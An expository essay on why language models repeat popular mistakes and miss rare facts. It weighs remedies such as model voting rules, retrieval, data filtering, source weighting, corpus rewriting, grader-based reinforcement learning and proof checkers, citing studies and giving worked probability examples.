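Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that, under certain assumptions, a version of the method does worse than a plain vote. They use software, rather than the models' own predictions, to estimate how likely one model is to give an answer. The estimate is based on what the others answered and how often the models have agreed on other questions.

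Suppose two models are always right on yes-or-no questions and two others guess at random. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. The method discounts the accurate models' votes because they always agree, which makes each vote predictable from the other. The guessers' agreement is less predictable, so the method gives their votes more weight and picks the wrong answer. Overall, it is right 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a plain vote that breaks ties at random.

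Ai and colleagues explain the result by arguing that language models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds, so the method has less to correct. That is hard to reconcile with the shared errors that other researchers have measured. Another reason may be that the method's predictions come from averages over many questions. Someone who knows about Harrisburg can predict that this question will fool people, but an average rate of agreement doesn't show which questions will.

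### Counting predictable agreement in an answer's favour

Ai and colleagues propose reversing the calculation. Their rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, estimates how much support each answer would have had if the other models had answered differently, then picks the answer whose actual support exceeds this estimate by the most. Agreement between models that usually agree now counts in an answer's favour, and the rule gets every question in the example right.

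The main proof assumes that models' answers are related only through the truth. Copies of the same model break this assumption. Suppose two voters are copies of one model that guesses, while the other two are independent and each right 90% of the time. If the other two give the same answer and the copies give a different one, the rule sides with the copies because they always agree with each other, even though the other two are right about 99% of the time in such cases.

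Ai and colleagues extended their theory to some related models and tested eight models, two from each of four families. The inverse rule still beat a plain vote, but by at most one point on each of three datasets.

Their second proposal gives more accurate models more weight. For a question with K options, a model that is right with probability x gets the weight

ln[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)].

On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, more than the combined weight of five models that are each right 60% of the time. When the right answers aren't available, the software estimates each model's accuracy from how often the models agree. A model can therefore gain weight by sharing the others' mistakes.

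With four strong models, this weighting raised accuracy on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, from 89.3% to 90.4%, still below the best single model's 91.0%. On the questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, it raised accuracy from 17% to only 25%. The right answer could get at most two votes on these questions, so a plain vote could pick it only by a lucky tie-break.

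A developer who has some questions with known answers can measure accuracy directly instead of estimating it from agreement. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected probability forecasts from 15 models and used 160 questions with known outcomes to learn how to combine them. On 94 later questions, resolved after every model's training data ended, the learned combinations were more accurate than any single model or simple average. The models' errors therefore differed enough for combining forecasts to help, but learning which forecasts to weight more heavily required known outcomes.

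## Do retrieval, data selection or different training correct the problem?

Voting can only choose among answers that models already give. To get other answers, developers can supply documents when a model answers, change the text it learns from, or change what its training rewards.

### When search helps

In retrieval, software looks for passages that match a question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested this on about 14,000 questions whose subjects ranged from obscure to famous. On the 4,000 questions whose subjects had the least-viewed Wikipedia pages, GPT-3 got 19% right from memory. GPT-Neo, an open model with only 2.7 billion parameters, did better when given one paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia.

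Retrieval raised GPT-3's accuracy by about seven points across all the questions. It corrected wrong answers on 17% of the questions but replaced right answers with wrong ones on another 10%. The search had found a paragraph containing the answer for 88% of the questions where retrieval corrected GPT-3, but for only 14% of those where it introduced an error.

Retrieval helped least on well-known subjects, where GPT-3 could often answer from memory. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed searching only when a subject's page views fell below a threshold. The best version of this rule got 46.5% of the questions right, 5.3 points more than any system that treated all questions alike. The rule is reasonable for a question about who directed a film, because the model is more likely to know the answer if the subject is famous. It would work badly for common myths, which tend to concern well-known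 subjects, because the system would repeat them from memory without searching.

More recent models still benefit from search. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 models on one set of questions from memory and on another with a search tool. These are some of the results, in percentages:

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
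| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8 | 67.3 |

The two sets contain different questions, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure how much each model gained from searching. But the 15 models' scores ranged from 16% to 76% from memory and only from 60% to 84% with search, so a model that remembers little can still answer fairly well if it can look things up. Even the best model got about one in six search questions wrong.

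### Rare names are hard to find too

A search program can also fail on rare facts. Many systems use dense retrievers, which turn the question and every passage into lists of numbers and return the passages whose numbers are most similar. They learn to do this from examples, so they represent common names better than rare ones. *RPDR* (2026) describes retrievers that matched only the common part of an unusual name, such as "John", and so returned passages about the wrong person.

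*With Argus Eyes* (2026) concludes that retrieval alone doesn't close the gap on long-tail facts, because the retriever inherits a similar gap. Older keyword search, which matches exact words, often does better on simple questions about named things. Mallen and colleagues found that keyword search worked best for the least popular subjects, although a dense retriever did better overall.

Retrieval can also make answers worse when it returns passages that don't contain the answer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report by the Russian search company Yandex on its own language model, describes a test in which developers gave the model questions along with related documents that did not contain the answer. Scores were 30% to 40% lower than on the same questions without documents. After the developers trained the model on examples with irrelevant documents, the drop was 10%.

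Retrieval helps little with facts that everyone knows, because people rarely write them down. For example, a search for the nearest car wash will return addresses and prices, but probably not the fact that the car has to be there to be washed.

### Counting again inside the search results

If most pages on a question are wrong, most of the search results may be wrong too. Suppose 70% of the pages give the false answer X, and a search returns five pages at random. X will have a majority in 84% of searches, so a model that sided with the majority would be wrong more often than a person who opened one page at random. Real search engines try to rank reliable pages higher, but this helps only to the extent that they succeed.

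*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that a majority vote over retrieved sources often amplified misinformation when the results contained too much of it. Information about the sources' credibility helped models resolve conflicting evidence.

Credibility can lose to repetition, however. In *Whose Facts Win?*, 13 open models saw tables that disagreed about fictional people, places and products. When each side had one table, the models generally preferred a government source to a social media account. The researchers then gave the social media side more support in three ways:

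- When two accounts each had their own copy of the table, all the models switched to the social media version. The average shift was 34 percentage points.
- When a single table named both accounts as its sources, the models kept their preference for the government, and the shift was only 6 points.
- When the same account's table appeared twice, the models switched again, with an average shift of 30 points.

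The number of supporting sources therefore mattered much less than seeing the same text twice. Someone following Goldman's recommendation would instead give the second account some weight and the repeated table none.

Instructing models to ignore repetition reduced its effect but usually didn't restore their original preferences between sources. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same probabilities with repeated tables as the original model gave without them. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference. The training used neat tables and two possible answers, so it may not work as well on ordinary web pages, where repeated claims appear in different words.

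*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compares how models respond to paraphrases of one web page and to paragraphs from different pages. It uses yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with web paragraphs on each side. Four models first answered from memory, then saw up to ten paragraphs that all opposed their answer. They changed their answers on 63% to 68% of the questions when the paragraphs came from different pages, and on 70% to 77% when the paragraphs were rewrites of a single page.

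Naphade concludes that models confuse repetition with consensus, but the comparison is less clear-cut because the separate pages often contained poor evidence. An automatic grader rated three quarters of the paragraphs weak, and one published example of evidence about diamond mining is only a reference to a journal article. Several rewrites of a good argument might reasonably persuade a reader more than several irrelevant paragraphs. Even so, the models gave the rewrites far more weight than one argument deserves.

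Paraphrases had less of an advantage when the models were first given one paragraph from each side. For Llama 3.1 70B, the largest open model tested, separate pages then had more influence than paraphrases, though smaller models did not show this consistently. A search system could therefore reduce the problem by looking for pages that disagree.

The model would still have to tell the user about the disagreement. In Naphade's test of whether models could detect a conflict, they flagged one about 90% of the time. But *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that models answering questions from contradictory documents overwhelmingly gave a single answer without mentioning the contradiction. Most models ignored information in Russian more often than chance would predict, and several favoured whichever document was in the language of the question.

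### When the old answer comes back with the new one

Retrieval is the obvious remedy for facts that changed after a model's training ended, but a search may return the outdated statement along with the correction. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They gave models numbered statements and told them that a higher number meant a newer statement, which replaced any older one it contradicted.

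Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered all 74 questions correctly when each question came with the newest statement and three unrelated ones. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated answer, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the model gave the outdated answer.

The test used invented updates, and the outdated answers often matched the real world. One update named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, replacing Pierre Beaumarchais, the real author. The models may therefore have preferred the old answer because thousands of training texts support it, and not because they misunderstood the order. Yet they did answer "Thomas Kyd" when the prompt left Beaumarchais out. What the models had learned in training seems to have prevailed only when a document in the prompt agreed with it.

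When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 tokens to 512, Qwen2.5's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, although the newest statement was present every time. They suggest that systems should remove outdated statements or clearly mark them as inactive. This is feasible in a company database where someone records each change, but harder on the open web, where few old pages are marked as out of date.

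### What filters throw away

Developers can also change the training text. Most start by filtering it, and the filters behind DCLM-Baseline, a widely used open collection, keep only about 2% of the web text they process. Such filters select text by features like language, repetition and resemblance to good writing, without checking whether it is true. A careful textbook from 1960 that blames stress for ulcers would pass, and a clumsy web page with the only record of a village's founding date might be removed.

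Yandex's developers measured this loss. They used a search engine to find pages that helped answer factual questions, then checked whether their training corpus contained them. It contained only 35% of the pages. Filters had removed another 24% from the raw corpus, and the developers had never collected the remaining 41%.

The filters therefore removed about two in five of the useful pages that reached them. If each page faces the same risk independently, a fact that appears on five pages has a 1% chance of disappearing altogether, compared with 17% for a fact on two pages and 41% for a fact on one. So even a filter with no bias against rare facts would remove them most often.

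Better filters can reduce the loss of useful pages. The Yandex developers found that a small classifier had rejected pages that a larger one, with eight billion parameters, correctly recognised as useful. Running the larger classifier on every page would have taken more than 200,000 GPU hours, so they first removed the least promising pages with filters that needed less computation and used the large classifier only for the last 5%. They estimate that this sequence keeps about 95% of the relevant pages that enter it.

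*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) recommends using filters mainly to remove bad text at scale, rather than to select a small set of excellent documents, which would lack variety. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue that with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at all. They trained models on 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text if they were trained long enough.

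Large models even learned something from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", which is a clue that they are connected.

The study mainly measured how well the models predicted other text, not how many rare facts they could recall or how often their answers were true. The researchers estimate that leaving a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens unfiltered might start to improve results at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, enough to train a trillion-parameter model on the whole crawl nearly 700 times. Until developers have that much computing power, they have to leave some text out. Mohri and colleagues also warn that false text that looks just like good text could do harm, though they did not find large amounts of it.

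### Giving some sources more weight

A developer can train on the best pages several times instead of discarding the others. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3's training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered web text.

In the seven-to-three example, suppose the three documents that correctly answer Y are encyclopedia articles, and each counts k times. The answer share of Y becomes

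3k/(7 + 3k),

which is 30% when k is 1 and 56% when k is 3. Any weight above 7/3 gives Y the majority. This corrects a popular mistake if the encyclopedia gets it right, but it strengthens the mistake if the encyclopedia repeats it. Facts that appear only in local newspapers or old reports also become a smaller part of the training text.

Labelling sources is a subtler way to favour good ones. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of invented people. In the main test, one eighth of the text described people who each appeared 100 times during training. The rest was "junk" describing 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once.

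With junk in the training data, the models stored as little as one-twentieth as much information about the people in the useful biographies, relative to model size, as they did without it. When the researchers put a special marker at the start of each useful biography, without telling the models what it meant, the models stored about half as much as they had without junk. When the models read each useful biography 300 times instead of 100, the marker removed the loss entirely.

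But the junk biographies were no less true than the others. The marker identified text that was worth memorising because it was repeated, not because it was reliable. If a propaganda network repeated its claims consistently under one web address, a model might learn to store those claims efficiently too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' reliability tags had a similar weakness, since a source counted as reliable if it agreed with other text.

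Labels also speed up ordinary pretraining. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that putting each document's web address in front of it let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match the benchmark results of normal training on 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found a similar speed-up with more detailed quality scores.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) offers two hypotheses for why this works. The model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or it may learn nothing about their quality and organise its knowledge better when related documents carry the same label. Only the first would help the model avoid popular mistakes, and faster progress on general benchmarks doesn't show which is right.

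### Writing rare facts many times

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that even when a model learns something from a few mentions, later training on common material can overwrite it. Developers can respond by generating more mentions. Yandex's developers took a sentence stating that Peter I founded Saint Petersburg in 1703 and generated from it a tour guide's speech, a passage in the style of a chronicle, and a question with its answer.

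In a small test, a model trained repeatedly on encyclopedia pages that contained the answers to a quiz scored 59.5%. Adding rewritten versions of the pages raised the score by 4.6 points, and adding both rewrites and questions raised it by 6.9. Training on rewrites without the original pages raised it by only 2.3 points, and training on questions alone barely raised it.

These gains disappeared at first when the developers trained for longer on a much larger corpus. They attribute this to the extra text, which made each useful fact a smaller share of the corpus. After they rewrote about 30% of their factual web pages, rather than only the most useful sources, the score on another factual test rose three points in a short run. A longer run that combined this with the other corpus improvements gained five points.

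Training on generated text can also give a model unwanted habits. The developers' question-and-answer pairs about people's ages always included birth dates. After an example that mentioned Pushkin's year of birth, the model gave other dead writers' years of birth when asked how old they had been. The problem disappeared in the examples the developers tested once they varied the style of the pairs.

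Rewriting a fact in many ways deliberately repeats it without adding evidence, and also repeats any mistake in the original page. The method is therefore a good remedy for rare but well-established facts, but it is dangerous when nobody has checked the fact. For legal texts, Yandex's developers checked the citations and left out laws no longer in force before training on the result.

### Rewriting everything

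In June 2025 Elon Musk announced a much more extensive plan. His company xAI would use its Grok model to rewrite the entire body of human knowledge, adding what was missing and deleting errors, and then train a new model on the result. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia whose articles Grok writes.

Rewriting training text is a reasonable option because it can correct one sentence and leave the rest of a page, whereas a filter can only keep or discard the whole page. A rewriter could also add a notice that a guideline has changed, or state an obvious fact that people leave out. Developers already make hidden judgments about truth and quality when they filter and weight data. If they published the rewritten text, outsiders could at least inspect those judgments.

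Someone still has to decide what counts as an error in the training texts. If a model is used for this, its judgments will depend on what it learned from those same texts, and it will be most confident where they agree. A model trained on everything in print in 1985 would probably have labeled the bacterial explanation of ulcers a mistake.

When most texts are wrong, ordinary training does less permanent damage than a rewriter that changes texts to match the majority. If 30% of texts give the right answer, a model trained on them still gives it some probability, and later training can increase that. The rewriter would remove the occasional correct minority answer along with the many wrong ones, so no model could learn the correct answer from the rewritten texts.

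If the company's owner or staff decide instead, they may be more accurate than the majority on some questions and less accurate on others. Every model trained on their version will share their mistakes, so agreement between those models will be even weaker evidence that a claim is true. A safer method would keep the original texts and add dates, corrections and notes about disputes, so a later reader could still disagree with the rewriter.

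### Rewarding accurate answers

Reinforcement learning can correct a popular mistake without changing the corpus, but only if the person or program that grades the answers recognises the mistake. It can also bring out facts the model has already stored and reward the model for saying "I don't know".

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a model gives an answer probability p before this stage, and the answer earns an average reward r. With the usual penalty for straying from the earlier model, the ideal result is a new probability proportional to

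p × e^(r/β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Take the seven-to-three example again, with Y true and β set to 0.5. A grader that gives Y a reward of 1 and X a reward of 0 raises the probability of Y from 30% to 76%. A grader that shares the popular mistake and does the reverse lowers it to about 5%. If the grader is unsure and gives average rewards of 0.6 for Y and 0.4 for X, Y rises only to 39%, and X remains the more likely answer.

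People can't grade millions of answers, so developers often use another language model as the grader. That model may have learned the same mistakes from much the same text. If so, its grades would not reveal those mistakes, because both models would give the same wrong answers.

Giving the grader a reference document helps, but grading remains difficult. Cheng and colleagues checked their automatic grader for questions about images against human annotators. The grader was given written notes on the facts in each image, and it caught 78% of the contradictions that the annotators found. But the annotators had marked only 63% of the contradictions it reported. Training with such a grader would penalize many accurate answers.

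Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, dealt with a related problem. They first trained a model on many rewrites of new facts, then used a common method, training it on pairs of answers to prefer a reference answer to its own. About two thirds of the model's own answers were already factually right and differed from the reference mainly in length or wording, so standard training would make those right answers less likely along with the wrong ones.

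Their method uses a second model to identify which of the first model's answers are right, and reverses the preference in those pairs. If a fraction p of the answers are wrong, each reversed pair gets the weight p/(1 − p). With two wrong answers and three right ones, the weight is 2/3, so the three reversed pairs together weigh as much as the two normal ones, and the differences in style cancel while the difference in facts remains.

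On a test of facts that change over time, a model trained with Yamamoto and Kawahara's approach scored 98.2%, giving the old or new answer according to the period in the question. Earlier methods that edit a model's parameters directly tend to overwrite the old fact. Models edited with two standard methods recalled it only about 2% of the time, though the tests were not identical. Yamamoto and Kawahara's approach can therefore teach a new answer without erasing the old one. But the grader judges answers against a reference answer or source document, so a wrong source would make the model more consistently wrong.

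### Rewarding answers that a program can check

In some fields, a program can check an answer regardless of how many people believe it. Developers can run code against tests, and a proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

A checker makes even a very unlikely correct answer useful. If a model finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one in 50,000 attempts, and the checker will identify it. A vote among the same attempts would almost certainly choose a wrong answer. Once the checker has identified a valid proof, training can make similar proofs more likely, but the method needs at least one success.

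A result from 2026 shows how far a checked answer can go beyond the training text. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. In November 2026 Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who proposed the conjecture, announced a proof of it in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

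The conjecture had appeared in many papers, but nobody had proved it, so no training text contained a proof. The proof checker Lean has certified the argument, and its result did not depend on how many papers had repeated or doubted the conjecture. Human experts have also worked through the argument and understood it. Their review matters because Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. The model isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of its ability came from training against checkers.

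For most questions in this subject, no program can check answers the way Lean checks proofs. Lean can't determine when Mother Teresa was born or whether an ulcer has a bacterial cause, because neither follows from axioms. A program would have to consult a document to check the birth date, and its answer would be only as reliable as that document. Researchers had to run trials on patients to check the cause of ulcers.

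Events eventually settle some other questions, such as whether a weather forecast or an election prediction was right, and a developer can reward a model accordingly. This method is slow, and it doesn't work for claims about the distant past or events that nobody recorded. Training on proofs may make a model better at spotting contradictions in general, but it can't supply an observation that is missing from the training text, and a popular mistake may not contradict anything else in that text.

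### Which correction addresses which failure

The table compares these corrections with those from earlier sections.

| Correction | Facts rarely written down | Common knowledge nobody states | Popular mistakes | Correct answers that are new or held by a minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Helps if a page exists and the search finds it | Little help | Helps if good corrections rank highly | Helps with new facts, but old pages can override them |
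| Quality filtering | Can discard the only source | Little effect | Misses mistakes in well-written text | Can discard the few texts that are right |
| More weight for reference works | Helps only with facts they include | Little help, since they also omit the obvious | Helps if they contradict the mistake | Harms if they are out of date |
| Source labels | Help models store facts from useful sources | No clear benefit | May help if trusted sources disagree with the mistake | May favour established sources |
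| Rewriting rare facts in many forms | Helps if the original is right | Could help once someone has stated the fact | Multiplies any mistake in the original | Helps once someone has identified the right answer |
| Rewriting the whole corpus | Could add mentions | Could add what people omit | Depends on who decides what is true | May erase them |
| Rewarding factual accuracy | Brings out facts the model has stored | Helps if graders test for it | Helps only if the grader knows better | Helps only if the grader knows better |
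| Training against a checker | No help with arbitrary facts | Little help | Works where a program can check the answer | Can reward proofs and programs that no text contains |
| Credit for "I don't know" | Reduces guessing | Little help | Fails when the model is confident | Fails when the model is confident |
| Asking people to state the obvious | No help | Modest help | No help | No help |
| Lowering the probability of popular options | Helps if the right answer is obscure | No clear benefit | Helps if the popular option is wrong, harms if it is right | Same risk |
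| Voting among models | Helps if wrong guesses scatter | Helps if errors differ | Entrenches shared mistakes | Usually favours the old or majority answer |
| Removing duplicates | Can reduce useful repetition | No help | Removes copies but not paraphrases | Helps only if the majority consists of copies |
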